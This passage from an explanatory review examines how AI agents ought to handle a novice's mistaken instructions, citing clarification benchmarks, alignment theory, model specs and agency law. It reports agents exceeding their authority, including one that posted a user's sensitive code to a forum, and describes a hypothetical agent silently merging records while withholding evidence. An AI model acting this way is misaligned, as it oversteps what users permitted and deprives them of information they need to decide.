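A permission request that includes both addresses also works as a question, because it gives the volunteer a reason to doubt her rule. Agents can ask such questions at any point, and users can learn to write fuller descriptions before the work starts. Each repair works only if somebody has the missing knowledge, which the volunteer often lacks.

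### When is a question worth asking?

A clarification request, in which the agent asks the user about missing or doubtful information, has a cost even when the answer is useful. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, list three costs: the question interrupts the user's other work, the job waits for a reply, and too many questions wear away the user's trust. They argue that an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the answer exceeds these costs. For a single question, we can write this as

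value of asking = a × (L₀ − L₁) − c

L₀ is the expected loss from the agent's best choice without asking, and L₁ is the expected loss from its best choice after hearing an answer. The probability that the user can answer at all is a, and the loss from asking the question itself is c.

The volunteer's list has 60 pairs of matching names, and in 45 of them both records belong to one person. If the agent cannot see any addresses, it would put the chance that a given pair is one person at 75 per cent. A wrong merge takes an hour to put right, because two donors need apologies and new totals. A missed duplicate takes ten minutes, because the donor receives two partial totals and writes in to complain. Answering a question takes the volunteer two minutes.

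If the agent merges the two records without asking, the expected loss is 0.25 × 60 = 15 minutes. If it leaves them separate, the expected loss is 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 minutes. Leaving them separate is the better choice, so L₀ is 7.5 minutes. An answer that is certain to be right removes this whole loss, so asking saves a net 7.5 − 2 = 5.5 minutes.

The value falls quickly as the volunteer becomes less reliable. If the agent follows her answer, and she is right with probability r whichever answer is true, the remaining loss is 22.5 × (1 − r) minutes.

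| The volunteer's answers | Expected loss after asking (minutes) | Value of asking (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 5.5 |
| Right 90% of the time | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Right 80% of the time | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Right 70% of the time | 6.75 | −1.25 |
| Right 80% of the time, but she can answer only half the questions | 6.0 | −0.5 |
| Always "same person", and the agent ignores her | 7.5 | −2.0 |
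| Always "same person", and the agent believes her | 15 | −9.5 |

Under these assumptions, asking her is worthwhile only if she is right at least about 76 per cent of the time. The last row fits her best, since she believes that the same name means the same person. Her answer adds nothing to what she has already written, but it leads the agent to make a merge it would otherwise have avoided. An agent therefore needs to estimate how much the user knows about the particular point, as well as its own uncertainty.

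### How much performance do answers restore?

Pu and colleagues measured what answers are worth on longer jobs. They began with complete tasks from MCP-Atlas, TheAgentCompany and SWE-Bench Pro, the three benchmarks that Gulati and colleagues used to study the timing of corrections. A language model marked passages that could be removed from each task and labelled them as goal, constraint, input or context. It also scored each passage from 0 to 1 for how critical it was and how easily an agent could guess it, which gave a priority for removal:

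priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The researchers deleted one or two passages at a time from task descriptions and ran agents on the results. Sometimes every attempt failed, sometimes the outcomes varied, and sometimes the agents reliably worked out what was missing. The researchers discarded descriptions that had become different but complete tasks, as when "find all users between 18 and 34" became "find all users". This left 285 incomplete tasks, which agents attempted with and without a tool for asking questions of a simulated user who had the original text.

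The table gives the results for MCP-Atlas. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Runs in which it asked (%) | Success, full task (%) | Success, incomplete task (%) | Success, incomplete task with a user to ask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 100 | 47 | 78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 100 | 42 | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63 | 100 | 46 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 87 | 39 | 71 |
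| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 93 | 44 | 65 |

Asking questions restored 43 to 67 per cent of the lost performance. There are three perfect scores because the researchers kept only tasks that these three models had already solved at least once.

Results on the other benchmarks were less encouraging. On the office tasks of TheAgentCompany, no model gained more than about 7 percentage points, although GPT-5.2 asked questions in 87 per cent of its runs. On code repair, GPT-5.2's score rose from 69 to 91 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 11 per cent of runs and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked any.

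On MCP-Atlas, answers about missing constraints helped as much as answers about missing inputs. This seems to conflict with the results of Huang and colleagues, whose agents rarely asked about constraints and would have gained little from asking. But Pu and colleagues use "constraint" mainly for thresholds, filters and methods, such as whether the "top" customers are those who spend most. An agent needs that information to produce the result, but it can produce a result without knowing the limits on what it may access or change.

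How often a model asks questions also depends on what it is told about the user's availability. When the instructions said that the user was sitting in the session and waiting to help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and the answers raised its average progress by 25.6 percentage points. When the instructions described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. It asked more than twice as many questions in the first case, and the gain was about 50% larger. A novice can tell the agent that she has time for questions without knowing anything about the field.

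### Too few questions and too many

An agent that asks about everything could easily do well on a test that only counts the gaps it finds. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, therefore also penalise irrelevant questions. Their 300 tasks involve repairing software or querying databases, and each contains three to five gaps, ambiguities or contradictions. A simulated human answers a question only if it concerns one of these, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The score combines recall R, the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and precision P, the share of its questions that were relevant:

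Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has 80 per cent recall but only 8 per cent precision, which gives it a score of 14.5 per cent.

When given all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 per cent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for what was missing, it solved 39.3 per cent, the best result of the four models. Gemini 3.1 Pro found almost as many gaps as Claude (59 against 61 per cent), but only 36 per cent of its questions were relevant, compared with 54 per cent of Claude's. GPT-5.4 found 23 per cent of the gaps and solved 17.3 per cent of the tasks. On software repair, no model solved more than 9.4 per cent of the tasks. The scoring is strict, because an agent that misses one of four gaps fails the whole task.

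Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. In one database task, for example, the user wants to count "quick pit stops", but nothing in the database or its documentation defines "quick". When the researchers removed Claude's access to the database, so that it could only read the task and ask questions, the share of gaps it found fell from 61 to 11 per cent. This complicates the advice to ask early, which follows from Gulati and colleagues' timing results. An agent that asks before looking at anything lacks the information to ask the right questions, so the best time for most questions is after it has inspected the material and before it changes anything.

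Claude also did not always act on a gap it had noticed. In 45 per cent of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents ask questions in nine simulated everyday apps, including shopping, email and payments. In its 516 tasks, the agent may have to choose between several matching items, report that a request is impossible, or get approval before an expensive step. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 48.6 per cent. In failed runs, agents asked only 37 to 40 per cent of the necessary questions, and fewer than half of the questions they did ask were necessary.

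Chen and colleagues also varied what the user contributed. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 78.1 per cent of tasks when it received the user's knowledge at the start, 41.8 per cent when it had to ask, and 12.8 per cent when the simulated user refused to tell it anything. The last condition is the closest of the three to a novice who cannot answer, and it shows how much the benefit of asking depends on the user's answers.

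### Finding out which task the user means

A good questioner can sometimes discover a task that the user describes only vaguely. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues at Stanford (2026) tested this ability, which they call task alignment, separately from the ability to do the work. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a mathematical model of acting when part of the situation is hidden. Here, the hidden part is what the user wants.

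In one case, a simulated user wants a particular toy excavator but starts with "I need something to keep him busy." The model can converse with the user for up to 15 turns before it commits to a choice. After each turn, it ranks 15 candidate tasks, one of which is correct, in a separate conversation that the user does not see. Random guessing would succeed about 7 per cent of the time.

Across 14 models, the average success rate was 22 per cent for shopping, 28 per cent for professional work and 32 per cent for computer tasks. The models differed widely, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 61 per cent on the computer tasks. GPT-5.4 usually committed itself within about two turns. The researchers turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting, so the figures may understate what the models could do with more reasoning.

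People did better than the typical model on an easier version in which the simulated user began with a more concrete request. Fifty participants each questioned the user about one of five products and identified the right one 48 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for the typical model. The best model reached 36.9 per cent, close enough to the human rate that the gap could be chance. When models instead read the conversations that people had led, their typical success rate rose to 49.5 per cent, so they could evidently interpret the answers once somebody had asked useful questions.

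In all four benchmarks, the simulated user either has the correct answer or withholds it, and never confidently gives a wrong one. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit on how much questions can help a novice than to an estimate of it. The models are also several versions old, and the newest models that Zhao and colleagues tested reliably stopped to ask when they could see two matching records.

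### Why training can discourage questions

Language models learn part of their conversational behaviour from people who rate their replies. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) explains why this could teach models not to ask clarifying questions. Suppose a user asks whether an outfit is appropriate for an event. One reply says yes, and another asks what the user is wearing and what the dress code is. A rater who sees only these two replies may well prefer the first, because it contains an answer.

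The second reply might lead to much better advice, but only in the next message. Suppose the guess is worth 4 points out of 10, while the question is worth 1 but leads to an answer worth 9. A rater who scores single replies will prefer the guess. Training on such ratings maximises the value of the next reply rather than the whole conversation. Raters also have to guess what the original user wanted, so they may not notice that a confident answer rests on a wrong assumption.

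Herlihy and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually answered directly even when a request lacked critical information. They attribute this to training on single replies rather than whole conversations. The finding fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because they did not train a model each way and compare the two. They also distinguished clarifying, which means asking at most three questions, from interrogating, which means asking more. Rewarding a model for every question would teach it to interrogate users instead of answering too soon.

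Later experiments rewarded good questions directly. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way. It gained 0.3 points for each relevant question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. The model learned to ask better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database work also helped with software work, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of questions for one field.

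Dai and colleagues trained a smaller model on their shopping conversations. It then identified the right product 23.6 per cent of the time, up from 15.2 per cent. Its confidence changed more, with confidently wrong answers falling from 53.0 to 18.8 per cent of cases. In most of the cases that made up this drop, the model was still wrong but now uncertain, which is useful if the harness lets it stop and ask.

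### Teaching people to state requirements

If omissions are the main problem, people could learn to leave out less. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a randomised experiment with 30 people who had little experience writing prompts.

Half of them spent 40 minutes practising how to state requirements, the conditions that a result must meet. They saw a finished Tetris game and examples of an email proofreader's work, and had to describe what each one did. A chatbot hinted at whatever they had missed or got wrong, for instance asking what was at the top of the board when they had forgotten the title. The system showed them an expert's version of each requirement they stated correctly, and could respond to a wrong or vague one with a game built on that mistake. For example, a participant who wrote only that keys should move the pieces might see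 a piece move upwards.

The other half received ordinary prompt training. They watched a 20-minute video on techniques such as giving the model a role, setting a format and including examples, and then practised on the same two tasks with ChatGPT.

Before and after training, everyone wrote prompts to reproduce other programs, such as a noughts and crosses game or a travel adviser. The score was the average of the percentage of the program's requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the percentage of the program's features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt. Training in requirements raised the average score by 19.1 percentage points, from 21.9 to 40.9, while ordinary training raised it by 0.7 points. The abstract rounds these gains to 20 and 1 per cent.

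Software that automatically improves prompts did not close the gap. It raised the second group's total gain to 7.3 points, but in 51 opportunities it never added the unusual requirement to cross out the winning cells. With a newer model, o3-mini, the benefit of the requirements training rose to 23 points because the model followed the participants' prompts more faithfully.

The two groups received different feedback as well as different lessons. The first got immediate and mostly accurate feedback on each requirement, while the second had to interpret ChatGPT's unpredictable output. Ma and colleagues suspect that the feedback was crucial. The experiment supports the training as a whole, but it can't show that a lecture on requirements would work by itself.

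The study also provides little evidence about people who don't know the field. The researchers chose tasks that needed no specialist knowledge, and every requirement was visible in the examples. After the training, participants left out fewer requirements (3.2 on average, down from 5.6) but stated slightly more wrong ones (0.7, up from 0.5). Such a course could teach the volunteer to specify the layout of the emails and the period they cover, but it would not teach her that somebody needs the original rows, and she might state her rule about names more precisely than before.

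### How experienced users write for an AI

More detail does not always improve a description, though experienced users tend to supply it. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, January 2026), 16 professionals each described a months-long project twice, once for a new human colleague and once for an AI, with 20 minutes for each version. The descriptions averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague.

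Participants mostly explained the purpose to the colleague and left the method open, but they gave the AI stricter instructions. All 16 specified what it should produce, half listed the sources it should use, and many said when it had to stop and report. They worried that it would take instructions too literally and proceed on a wrong assumption. One software engineer expected that an AI told to "use a database" might pick a sophisticated one that would be very hard to maintain, while a colleague would see that the project needed something simple.

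Nobody ran any of these descriptions, so the study documents what experienced users believe about AI but does not test whether the longer versions work better. They may not for a novice, because detailed instructions are useful if the person writing them knows the right method. Kimball's engineer would have specified his method for restricted samples in detail, and an obedient agent would have followed it and gotten the wrong answer. A novice may do better to describe the situation and the purpose, and to be strict only about when the agent must stop.

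One participant, a user interface designer planning a home renovation, wrote useful instructions for a task outside his profession. He directed the AI to San Francisco's building and planning departments for the regulations, which he did not need to know himself.

Huang and colleagues also advise users to say whether they want a diagnosis, a proposed change or an applied change. Following this advice requires little expertise, though they have not tested it. If the volunteer had asked for a proposed list of merges, the agent could have made the same mistakes without altering a record.

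### Do standing instruction files help?

Many programmers write standing instructions for their coding agents in CLAUDE.md or the more general AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such files help by running four agents on 138 tasks from 12 software projects whose developers had written one. Success rose by 2.4 per cent on average with the developers' files and fell by 2 per cent with files the agents had generated themselves, but chance could explain either change. Both kinds led agents to explore and test more, and the files raised costs by over 20 per cent on average.

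Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, likewise found that context files had no measurable effect in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code passed 53.3 per cent of runs without the file and 55.6 per cent with it, while Codex passed 58.8 per cent without it and 56.9 per cent with it. Khatri examined the runs that narrowly failed and found that the agents had usually made a programming mistake that no fact in the file would have prevented. However, with only 17 tasks, the study would often have missed even a large effect.

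Both experiments counted a run as successful if the code passed its tests. Test results are a poor measure of whether instructions about what to leave alone help, and those instructions may be the most useful thing a file can contain. The agents did generally follow the instructions in the files. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code ran the suite an average of 2.4 times per job instead of 3.7. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting files to requirements that the agent could not find elsewhere in the project. In addition, Yang and colleagues found that models met a smaller share of requirements as the list grew longer.

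According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents follow outdated instruction files over the code they are working on. If office agents behave the same way, the volunteer's agent could follow a rule about names in its definition instead of the addresses in her list.

### Looking it up, asking the user or asking somebody else

Before an agent asks the volunteer anything, it should work out whether she is the right source. Her job involves facts that the agent can look up, facts that only she knows, and facts that neither of them knows.

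| What the agent needs to know | Where the answer is | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the two Anna Kowalskas have the same address | The donor list | Open both records |
| Why so many names appear twice | The payment records | Compare the dates and amounts of paired gifts |
| What the donors will use the totals for | Probably the volunteer | Ask her why the charity is sending the emails |
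| Whether anybody needs the original rows | The treasurer | Ask her who issues receipts, then have her consult that person |

Asking her about the addresses would waste her time, and her answer might be less reliable than the list. Asking her directly about the original rows would be risky, because she might say that nobody needs them. But she can say who issues the receipts.

In a similar task from Chen and colleagues, a user asks the agent to order some things for a brother, who has already sent the money. The agent finds that the payment doesn't match the total price and tells the user, who checks with the brother and learns that he forgot to mention one item. Neither the agent nor the user knew about the missing item, but the user could easily ask the brother about a sum of money.

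When the user does know the answer, the form of the question affects whether she can give it. No published experiment appears to have compared different forms on real novices, but the studies above suggest four forms that should suit them.

The agent can ask about a concrete case instead of a rule. If it asks "How should I identify duplicates?", the volunteer may repeat her mistake. "One Anna Kowalska lives in Leeds and gave £40, and another lives in Hull and gave £300. Do you know whether she moved, or could these be two people?" gives her a reason to think again. The agent should also make it easy for her to say that she doesn't know. In the earlier calculation, "I don't know" wastes two minutes, while a confident wrong answer that the agent believes wastes 9.5. The agent should ask only one question per message, because combining several was the most common fault that Pu and colleagues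 found in models' questions.

The agent can also show contrasting outcomes, as Ma and colleagues' system did with the Tetris piece that moved upwards. It could show the volunteer one donor's total for the calendar year beside the total for the tax year, instead of asking her to define "last year". She would then see that the choice matters, but she might still pick one arbitrarily, so the agent should also ask whether donors will copy the figure onto a tax return.

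Previews let the user react to something specific before the agent finishes. Petridis and colleagues propose that an AI should produce a rough draft of the result, try the whole process once on a small scale, and check in when it meets an ambiguity. They based these proposals on what their participants wanted and have not tested them. A preview also has to include the evidence that could expose a mistake, such as the two original records behind a merged total. Jo and colleagues warn that a first draft can narrow what a user considers next, so two different drafts may be safer than one.

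Finally, the agent can ask for facts from the user's life or work. A customer is more likely to know their street than their record number, and asking for the street distinguished two customers with the same name in Zhao and colleagues' shop. The volunteer knows when she first noticed the duplicates and what she was doing at the time. If she says they appear every month after she imports the payments, she has given the agent the best clue to the real problem, whether or not she realizes it.

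## Should an agent follow a mistaken description, correct it or depart from it?

Suppose the volunteer mentions that the duplicates appear after each import, and the agent traces them to the import program. The agent then has good evidence that she asked for the wrong job. It could merge the records anyway, explain the problem and wait for her decision, or go ahead with the job she would have wanted.

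The task a user intends is the standard for judging her description, but that alone doesn't entitle the agent to carry out that task without asking her. Similarly, a surgeon who knows which operation a patient would choose if he understood his illness still needs the patient's consent.

### Six things an agent could follow

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things that an AI system might follow, mainly considering one person with one agent. What the agent should do with the donor list depends on which of the six it follows.

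| What the agent follows | What it does with the donor list |
|---|---|
| Instructions: what she tells it to do | Merges all 60 pairs with matching names and sends the emails |
| Expressed intentions: what she means | Merges the same pairs, unless it gives more weight to her aim of one record per donor than to her rule about names |
| Revealed preferences: what her behaviour shows she prefers | Merges them, if she has merged matching names by hand before |
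| Informed preferences: what she would want if she were rational and informed | Removes the double entries, keeps the original rows and sends totals for the tax year |
| Interests: what is objectively best for her | Perhaps urges her to hand the job to the treasurer, so that nobody blames her for mistakes |
| Values: what it morally ought to do | Also tells donors that earlier totals were wrong, even if she would rather not |

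Expressed intentions are the hardest to apply. The volunteer intends to give each donor one record and to merge the two Anna Kowalskas. She doesn't know that these intentions conflict, so an agent that follows them has to choose between them. Gabriel warns that an intention can be misinformed even when the person expresses it clearly. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) extends the warning to instructions and preferences.

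Revealed preferences don't solve the problem, because an action based on a false belief can look exactly like one based on a preference. If she has merged matching names for years, an agent that watches her will learn to do the same. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that people's choices are not a sufficient guide to what an AI system should do for them.

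Informed preferences come closest to the intended task, but nobody can observe them. The agent has to start from what the volunteer says and does, then correct for what it believes she has got wrong. Any mistake it makes about her or her charity carries over into its estimate of what she would want if she were informed. Gabriel adds that a fully informed person may still want to harm herself or others. He favours principles that combine direction by the user with limits on what the agent may do.

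### Misunderstanding her and not trying to help her

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a narrower definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Suppose an AI buys apples because it believes its owner likes them, but the owner prefers oranges. Christiano counts the AI as aligned because it is trying to give the owner what he wants and is only wrong about what that is. Knowing more about the owner's preferences would make the AI more helpful, but not more aligned under this definition.

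In all of Christiano's examples, the assistant makes the mistake, whereas the rule about names is the volunteer's own mistake. Whether an agent that follows the rule is trying to do what she wants depends on what "wants" means. If she wants records with matching names merged, the agent is doing what she wants. If she wants correct records, the agent is trying to do what she wants but failing, like the AI that bought apples.

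A critic objected that an AI could meet this definition while helping someone with mistaken values do something harmful. Christiano replied that by "want" he meant an idealisation that is hard to define. He considers working out its meaning part of the alignment problem, so his definition does not settle what the agent should do for the volunteer.

Two agents could produce the same merged list but have different faults. One never compares the Kowalskas' addresses and needs to check more carefully. The other compares them, concludes that the women are probably different people, and merges the records without telling the volunteer. It withholds information she would obviously want, so it is hard to argue that it is trying to do what she wants.

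### The case for doing what she said

One reason for an agent to follow instructions is predictability, because the user knows what to expect and anyone who later finds an error can trace it to a sentence in the description. But the volunteer can't predict the effect of her own sentence. She expects a list with one entry per donor and gets one in which some entries combine two people. Predictability is more useful to the treasurer, who can read her rule and work out what happened to the records.

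A second reason is the user's authority. People are entitled to make decisions that others consider unwise, and an agent that overrides them for their own good treats them as incompetent. This objection is strong when the decision is about tone, priorities or acceptable risk, but much weaker when the user is wrong about a fact. The volunteer has authority over the mailing, but she is still mistaken if she treats two women as one person. She also has no authority to release the charity from its legal duties or to give up the donors' privacy.

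The agent may also be wrong about the mistake. There may be only one Anna Kowalska, who moved from Leeds to Hull. Models that challenge every premise can reject many true ones, as Wang and colleagues found with questions about cancer. But an agent that follows the rule also relies on a belief that may be false. Because it could be wrong, the agent has good reason to tell the user what it found rather than silently replace her plan.

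### The case for doing what she would want

The opposing argument has four steps:

1. The volunteer's instruction matters because of what she expects it to achieve.
2. If she understood what it would actually do, she would reject the result.
3. The agent knows this.
4. So the agent should do what she would ask for if she understood.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge that an official knows is unsafe, when there is no time to warn him. Mill thought the official could seize the man without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river".

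The first premise is true of the donor totals, which nobody wants for their own sake. It is less true of an appeal letter, where the volunteer may want to keep her own wording because it is hers, even if another version would raise more money.

The second premise depends on how much she would learn. If she knew only about the Kowalskas, she might add an exception for them, but if she also knew about the import program, she would drop the merge. In matters of taste, her answer could even depend on which draft she saw first. Jo and colleagues describe half-formed wishes of this kind.

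The third premise often fails because the agent doesn't have all the facts either. It may know about the import but not the receipts, so its improved plan could still destroy records the treasurer needs.

Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because if the facts would change her mind, the agent can tell her the facts. Her informed preference is then actual rather than hypothetical, and the agent learns whether it was right about her. Mill similarly wrote that if the danger is uncertain, the official should only warn the man. An agent usually has time to send a message. If the volunteer is asleep, it can normally stop before the emails and wait until morning.

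### When does a disobedient robot do better?

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse this conflict mathematically in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take an action, and the robot can obey or do something else. Each action a has a list of features φ(a), such as how long it takes and what it costs. The person's preferences θ give the weight of each feature, so the action is worth θ·φ(a) to her. She knows θ, but the robot has to infer it from her orders.

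She sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that she orders action o is

P(o) ∝ exp(θ·φ(o) / β).

Here a larger β means more mistakes, the opposite of its meaning in inverse reward design. Milli and colleagues define the robot's autonomy advantage as the average amount by which its own choice is better than the one she ordered:

Δ = E[θ·φ(robot's action) − θ·φ(ordered action)]

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that makes the best use of a person's orders does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. This is because the robot can always do what it is told, so it departs from an order only when it expects to do better. They also prove that such a robot always obeys only if the person never makes a mistake.

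Suppose she can choose between an action worth 10 points to her and one worth 4. If β is 6, she orders the better action 73 per cent of the time. A robot that has learned her preferences gains her 6 points whenever she orders the worse one, or about 1.6 points per order on average. If β is 2, she orders the better action 95 per cent of the time and the robot gains her only about 0.3 points per order. The robot can help a careless person more in the long run, but it also takes longer to learn what she wants, because her orders are less reliable evidence.

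These guarantees require the robot to have a correct model of her. If its model leaves out something she cares about, it obeys less often than it should, and it can do worse than a robot that always obeys. Suppose an agent's model of an experienced fundraiser's preferences includes the number of rows in the donor list but not whether two records belong to the same person. She tells it to merge 45 pairs of records and leave 15 apart. Because the model represents her as wanting a short list, the agent treats the 15 exceptions as mistakes and merges records that belong to different people. Extra, irrelevant features in the model do much less damage. They make the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still does better than one that always obeys.

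Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect when a robot's model of a person's preferences is missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulations, and checks whether the preferences it would infer from each order make that order the best choice. If too many orders fail this check, the model is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when the model was complete.

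A simple estimate of a person's preferences can be safer than the theoretically best one. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of preferences that makes the person's orders most probable. A robot that uses it behaves the same way even if it misjudges how often the person gives mistaken orders, and is at least as likely to follow the first order as any other robot that acts on inferred preferences. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

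Their model fits a volunteer who types £500 instead of £50 better than one who believes that people with the same name are the same person. Random slips tend to cancel out over many orders, but the second volunteer's false belief does not. After 60 orders to merge matching names, a robot that expects only random slips would conclude that she values merging for its own sake, and further orders would make it more certain. The guarantee would still hold for a robot with a correct model of her false belief, but the robot would first have to discover that belief.

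### Do what is meant, and check

Software that guesses what its users mean is more than fifty years old. Milli and colleagues mention "Do What I Mean", a system that Warren Teitelman built around 1970 to correct programmers' errors automatically. According to the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, a programmer at Xerox's research centre once typed a command to delete his backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. He had none, so the system interpreted the command as an instruction to delete everything. It had deleted about half a dozen files before he stopped it.

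Seth Herd, who writes on alignment forums, proposes a step that this system lacked, called "do what I mean and check". A system would work out what a person means by an instruction, then check that it had understood correctly before doing anything important. Herd argued in the essay "Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI" (2024) that this is an easier target for developers than a complete set of human values. It also lets people correct the system as they learn more.

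The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, questions whether "do what I mean" will keep working as systems become more capable. Herd himself has acknowledged that a system that follows instructions will also follow them for people with bad aims.

This is a problem for novices, because the check goes to the person who made the mistake. If the agent asks, "Shall I merge the 60 pairs of records with matching names?", the volunteer will say yes, because the agent has correctly understood her request. The proposal can help a mistaken user only if the agent also checks what result she expects.

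### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to go beyond their specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want.

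Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several suggestions, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting it would be too liberal.

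The two companies take a similar approach to disagreement. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, wants models to clarify assumptions and offer critical feedback but leave decisions to users. An update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a user who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude considers wrong. Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug the user's way.

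Askell and Carlsmith also limit what Claude may do on its own initiative. If it notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If it won't do a task as requested, it should say so, and should not do a different task unless the user asks. An earlier version of OpenAI's Spec (2025) recommended controlling side effects, staying within bounds and giving users what they need to make informed decisions. The October 2026 revision changed the guidance on controlling and communicating side effects (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

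The companies differ more in how they justify these rules. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI uses a chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. The company does not want models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer to cultivate good judgment, and keep strict rules mainly for cases where errors would be severe or judgment might be unreliable.

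Under either document, the agent should tell the volunteer about the addresses and the import, and should not quietly replace the merge with a different job. It is less clear what the agent should do if she still insists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

The documents describe aims that models don't always achieve. OpenAI says current models do not yet fully meet the revised Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. Askell and Carlsmith make a similar admission about Claude.

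### How the law treats a principal's instructions

Human agents have worked under comparable rules for centuries. The American Law Institute summarises the American rules in its *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006). In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control.

The agent must interpret instructions as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the facts the agent knows. If the agent knows that the principal uses a word in an unusual sense, that sense applies. The agent must also obey lawful instructions, stay within the authority granted, and make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know.

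English courts have considered instructions that have two reasonable readings. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a merchant had ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius, who could obtain only about 400 tons and shipped that. He refused to accept it, but the House of Lords decided that the agents had acted in good faith on a reasonable reading of an ambiguous order. A letter to Mauritius took weeks then. In a 1983 case between two banks, the Court of Appeal observed that because communication is now fast, an agent who sees an obvious ambiguity may well have to ask about it before acting. An AI agent can usually reach its user in seconds, so by this reasoning it has less excuse for guessing.

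A human bookkeeper who noticed the two addresses would have to tell the volunteer. He would breach his duties by silently merging the records or by substituting his own plan. If she insisted on something lawful, he could obey or resign. These duties don't bind an AI agent itself, because the *Restatement* treats a computer program as its user's tool. But they show that obeying instructions and correcting mistakes are compatible, since one person can owe both duties.

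### How often agents exceed their authority

If developers encourage agents to act on what users would want, agents may also take actions users never authorised. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) started from agency law and measured how often this happens. They collected 44 documented cases of agents going beyond their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria, and a list of actions the user did not authorise.

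In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent is allowed to read the forum but not to post there in the user's name. In one run, it published some of the user's sensitive code in a reply, then correctly explained how to fix the error. A test that checked only the fix would have counted the run as a success.

The researchers ran four models in three harnesses, each at low and high reasoning effort. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort to 26.6 per cent for GLM 5.3 at high effort, both in OpenAI's harness. Agents that completed more tasks were no better at staying within their authority. Reasoning effort made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.1 per cent at high effort and 19.3 per cent at low effort.

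In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent of runs) than when they encountered malicious text meant to mislead them (17.6 per cent). The ordinary pressures included a vague scope, an urgent-looking item beside the task, and a permitted route that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut.

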